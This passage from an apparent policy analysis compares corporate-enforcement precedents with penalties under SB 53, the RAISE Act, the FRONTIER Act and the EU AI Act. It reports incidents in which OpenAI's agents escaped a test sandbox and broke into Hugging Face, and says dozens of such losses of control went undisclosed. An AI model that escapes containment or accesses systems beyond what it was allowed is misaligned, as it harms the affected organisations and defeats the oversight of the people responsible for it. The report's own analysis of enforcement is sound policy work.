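Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing pays or invests another $1.1 billion and chooses its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor warned that the deal would not secure the safety of the flying public, but he found that the law did not let him refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government (ArcaMax).

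In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal of the criminal charge against Boeing, and it did not decide whether dismissal was a good outcome. It also held that the victims' families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. The same court had ruled in 2023 that an earlier challenge was premature. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complains that his clients were first too early and then too late. The court has since refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

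Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company that breaks its promises can be prosecuted on the original charge. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken its promises, then gave it another agreement. Yet Boeing is weaker evidence than HSBC that large companies cannot be punished, because prosecutors did get Boeing to agree to plead guilty. It would probably have a conviction if the judge had accepted the deal. He objected partly to the limits on his role in overseeing the monitor. The department defended the 2025 agreement as a way to avoid an uncertain trial. It had some reason to worry, since the only person it charged over the crashes, a former Boeing pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

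### Large companies that did not escape

Prosecutors have convicted several very large banks since Holder's testimony, and the banks survived. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, more than its profit for the previous year. New York's bank regulator barred some of its business lines from clearing dollar payments for a year, but BNP kept its American licences.

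TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. It paid about $3 billion, and the Comptroller barred its American retail banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that prosecutors had arranged the plea to avoid a hearing on the bank's charter. Such convictions became possible partly because prosecutors and regulators agreed on the consequences in advance, so a guilty plea no longer carried the risk that had destroyed Andersen.

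Regulators can also punish a company severely without a conviction. Employees of Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had fixed its management. The cap lasted until June 2025. JPMorgan Chase, its largest rival, grew by more than half between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. The cap deprived Wells Fargo's shareholders of growth without stopping customers from using their accounts. The penalty also grew with each year that the bank failed to satisfy the regulator, whereas a fine stays the same however long a company takes to reform.

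In a 2013 article, *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff tested the fear that a criminal conviction will destroy a company. He looked at publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was a private partnership, so it was not in his sample. It was also unusual because its business depended almost entirely on its reputation for honesty, and because it needed a permission that a conviction took away automatically.

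His result shows that most large companies can survive a conviction, but it may make convictions look safer than they are. Prosecutors choose whom to convict, and if they gave deferred prosecution agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the convicted companies would be sturdier than the rest. HSBC would be missing from his data for that reason. The later guilty pleas by BNP Paribas and TD Bank are useful evidence because they involve the type of company that prosecutors had been most afraid to convict.

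### Which of these protections could an AI developer have?

Prosecutors in the HSBC case were worried about harm to customers, employees and other companies. An AI developer could gain similar protection from punishment if hospitals, banks and software companies relied on its models for their daily work, because suspending a model would immediately interrupt their services. The disruption would be smaller if customers could switch to another model. A company that uses a model for ordinary customer service might move to a rival's in days, but a hospital that has tested one model for a medical task would have to test the new one first. Suspending one AI model would also be more likely to send customers to competitors than to harm them, whereas a bank run spreads when frightened depositors withdraw money from healthy banks too.

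The number of competitors therefore matters, as it did for KPMG. If two developers supplied most of the market and a regulator shut one down, customers would depend on the other, which might not have enough chips to serve everyone.

The government's own dependence on a company also protects it. Boeing, for example, builds military aircraft. A conviction can disqualify a company from federal contracts unless officials grant an exception, and officials who need its products would have a reason to grant one. An AI developer whose models run inside defence or intelligence agencies could be in a similar position. But the government will disrupt a leading AI developer when it considers the matter serious enough, as it did when export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

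The cost of litigation already favours large developers. One contested case against a company with hundreds of lawyers could use up California's yearly budget for enforcing SB 53, and the law caps the penalties the state could win. The developer would also hold most of the evidence, including its training logs and internal test results, so the state would need experts to interpret records that the company's staff understand better. The state would often be sensible to settle even when it had a good case.

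An AI developer is much less likely to collapse as Andersen did. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, and no American state requires a licence to develop a frontier model, so a violation would not automatically end a developer's right to operate. Officials therefore have less reason to avoid imposing a modest penalty than prosecutors had with HSBC, but they also have less to threaten the company with.

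A growth cap like Wells Fargo's could give regulators a penalty between a small fine and a shutdown. A regulator could bar a developer that broke its safety commitments from training or releasing a more capable model until it had repaired its procedures, while customers could keep using its existing models. Such an order would hurt the largest developers most, because they have the most to lose by falling behind. Like the Wells Fargo cap, it would work only if the regulator had enough expert staff to judge when the company had improved. It would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

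Dodd-Frank tried to make large banks safer to close by requiring them to plan for their own failure. A law could similarly require AI developers with many critical customers to prepare for a suspension, for example by keeping an older model available or helping customers move to a competitor. But submitting a plan may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank submitted one in December 2022, under a separate rule for insured banks, and three months later the government still had to protect all of its depositors.

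## Fines and enforcement against the largest technology companies

A regulator willing to punish a very large company still needs a fine large enough for the company to notice. The American frontier laws cap fines at fixed dollar amounts, while the EU AI Act caps them at a share of worldwide revenue. This difference matters much less for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue than for one the size of Anthropic.

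### What the laws allow

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act originally set limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (CCIA), but the amended text lowered them to $1 million and $3 million (New York State Senate). The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation for each day it continues (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). In Europe, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

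Anthropic is a good test case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
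| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| RAISE Act as passed, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 0.015% |
| RAISE Act as passed, later violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.044% |
| RAISE Act as amended, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| RAISE Act as amended, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.0044% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 6% | 0.044% |
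| EU AI Act | About $17 million for the smaller company, $2 billion for the larger | 3.5% | 3% |

A fixed cap on fines shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows, unlike a cap set at 3% of revenue. At its current sales rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, California's cap per violation, in about eight minutes. California would have to prove about 2,000 violations to fine Anthropic as much as the European Commission could in one decision.

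The gain from breaking a rule also tends to grow with the company. If a model earns a tenth of annual sales, skipping a two-week test before its release gains the $500 million company about $1.9 million in sales and Anthropic about $260 million. SB 53's cap is about half of the smaller gain and less than half a percent of the larger. The European ceiling is roughly eight or nine times the gain for both companies, so it could deter either if the chance of a maximum fine were better than about one in eight.

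A fine of 3% of revenue would be zero for a laboratory with no sales, but the EU's alternative of €15 million means it could still be fined. Fixed daily penalties can be very large relative to a small company's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup with $30 million in annual revenue could in theory owe a full year's revenue for a single violation lasting 30 days. Penalties are usually well below the maximum, but the complaint about the burden on small firms has some force here.

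### The alleged violations of SB 53

The best-known allegations under SB 53 are those of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, against OpenAI. The first followed the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability.

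In September, the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which are easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, committed the company to assess each new model for four dangers and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which does not cover loss of control, one of the four dangers. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

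OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, but that would be a weak defence, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. Even so, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, about 0.02% of its 2025 revenue.

No public penalty has followed either set of allegations. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state examined and rejected the claims, is still examining them, or ignored them.

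### California sues OpenAI under older laws

California has acted over a different event, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

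California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, then sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

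OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point has some merit, but other companies' failures would not excuse misleading statements by OpenAI.

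The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the suit names two. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. But California courts can count misleading statements one by one, and the method of counting can matter more than the size of each fine. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had made 100,000 misleading communications, the combined maximum for the two defendants would be $500 million.

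Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. Unlike a penalty capped at $1 million, a claim on profits increases as a company earns more.

Other states have relied on general laws too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena.

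In November four private advocacy organisations also asked a California court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to change their conduct. They are not seeking money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

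None of these suits depends on a size threshold, and the states could bring the same claims against a ten-person company. The most serious American action so far against a leading AI developer therefore does not rely on the threshold of 10^26 training operations or the $500 million revenue test.

### The EU AI Office's first months

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and propose fines, according to Gao's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models.

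Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively. The office sent its first formal requests in late August under the title "Simple request for information", although Mätzler, a lawyer who advises on the Act, thought they were less simple than the title suggested. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but has announced no fine.

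Four months is too short a time to judge the office. The Digital Markets Act began to bind the largest platforms in March 2024, and the Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta that month and fined them 13 months later. Its case against X took almost two years. If the August requests had led immediately to formal cases that moved at the same pace, the first AI Act fine would come between autumn 2027 and summer 2028.

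### European fines on the largest technology companies

The record under other European laws is a better guide to how the Commission will use a percentage ceiling. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalised advertising or pay. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X sold blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity. National privacy regulators imposed the three largest fines under the GDPR.

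The shares below are approximate. They compare each fine with the maximum for the previous year's worldwide revenue, at exchange rates from the time.

| Company and date | Law and ceiling | Fine | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, April 2025 | Digital Markets Act, 10% | €500 million | 1.5% |
| Meta, April 2025 | Digital Markets Act, 10% | €200 million | 1.4% |
| X, December 2025 | Digital Services Act, 6% | €120 million | Up to about 85% |
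| Meta, May 2023 | GDPR, 4% | €1.2 billion | 28% |
| Amazon, July 2021 | GDPR, 4% | €746 million | 6% |
| TikTok, May 2025 | GDPR, 4% | €530 million | 10%, using ByteDance's revenue |

Apple's fine was about 0.15% of its annual revenue. That is a slightly smaller share than SB 53's maximum fine would take from a company with $500 million in sales. The Commission could have fined Apple almost 70 times as much. A cap set as a percentage of revenue allows fines large enough to matter to the largest companies, but it does not require regulators to impose them.

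X may be the exception. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $2.7 billion, and 6% of that is about $160 million, not much more than the fine. If the Commission also counted the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies, the fine would be a far smaller share of revenue.

Even so, if the EU were as restrained in enforcing the AI Act as it was with Apple, its fines would be larger than California can impose. A fine of 1.5% of the AI Act's maximum would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue about $30 million, or 30 times SB 53's cap for a single violation.

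Every company in the table has challenged its fine in court. Amazon lost its first challenge in March 2025 and appealed again. Under Irish law, the country's privacy regulator, which fined Meta and TikTok, cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, so a company can delay payment for years by challenging the fine. Appeals can also succeed.

Pressure from Washington makes the low fines harder to interpret. The White House called the fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion". After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 under ordinary competition law, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral. Enforcing the rules against American companies could therefore hurt a European startup that competes with them.

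The Commission may have kept the Apple and Meta fines low to avoid a trade war. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the Commission planned modest fines partly for that reason. The Commission attributed the size of the fines to the short time that the companies had been breaking a new law, which is also plausible. The pressure did not stop enforcement altogether, since the Commission imposed a larger fine on Google after the first tariff threats.

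The fines may also have mattered less than the orders that came with them. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025, just before the Commission could have begun imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue, or about $54 million. At that rate, the penalties would have exceeded the original fine within eleven days. Meta later agreed to offer its European users a version with less personalised advertising.

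### Suspending a model

An order to stop using a model can cost a developer much more than the fines in the American laws. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

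The cost of such an order is proportional to a company's size, even though the law sets no percentage. If a model earns a tenth of a company's revenue, a 45-day suspension costs the company about 1.2% of its annual sales, or about $6 million for the $500 million company and $840 million for Anthropic. But the penalty for defying the order is again a fixed sum. Thirty days of defiance would cost at most $300 million per violation, so a company of Anthropic's size might lose less by paying the penalty than by obeying. Deterring such a company therefore depends largely on the threat of criminal charges.

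The bill reserves this power for extreme cases. The break-in at Hugging Face, which exposed five customer datasets, would probably not have qualified. A regulator dealing with a string of smaller break-ins could impose only the daily fines. The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This would protect developers from improvised bans but leave officials without other options.

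Officials might also hesitate to hurt innocent customers, as prosecutors did in the HSBC case. The time limits reduce that problem a little, because interrupting a service for 45 days is easier to justify than closing a company.

Under a less prominent provision of New York's law, from January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than three minutes of sales for Anthropic.

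### Untested rules and unenforceable ones

Some of these laws have produced no fines because they are not yet in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The EU's powers are new, but the Commission's record suggests that it will eventually use them, probably to impose fines well below the maximum.

California's enforcement of SB 53 is harder to interpret, since the law's penalties have been available for eleven months and the September allegations rest on public documents. An official could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards in an afternoon, so if California does nothing about this case, it will be hard to blame a lack of technical staff. But the November lawsuit shows that the state is willing to act against one of the largest developers. The state may have preferred the older laws because they offer court orders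 and possibly much larger sums, and it could still add a claim under SB 53.

Other failures come from the text of the law, so greater willingness to enforce it would not fix them. California could not have punished OpenAI for failing to report the July attack, because the law did not require a report. It also cannot easily punish a company for breaking a vague promise. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on wording that OpenAI had written itself, and a developer that followed the dispute might reasonably decide to promise less, or to promise it less clearly. Illinois's yearly audits should make broken promises easier to find, but auditors will have the same difficulty when a company's framework is vague.

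Penalties are also harder to enforce against foreign companies. If DeepSeek passed the thresholds and ignored California's law, the state could win a judgment but find no American assets to collect. The European Commission could order such a model off the European market, but the order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.
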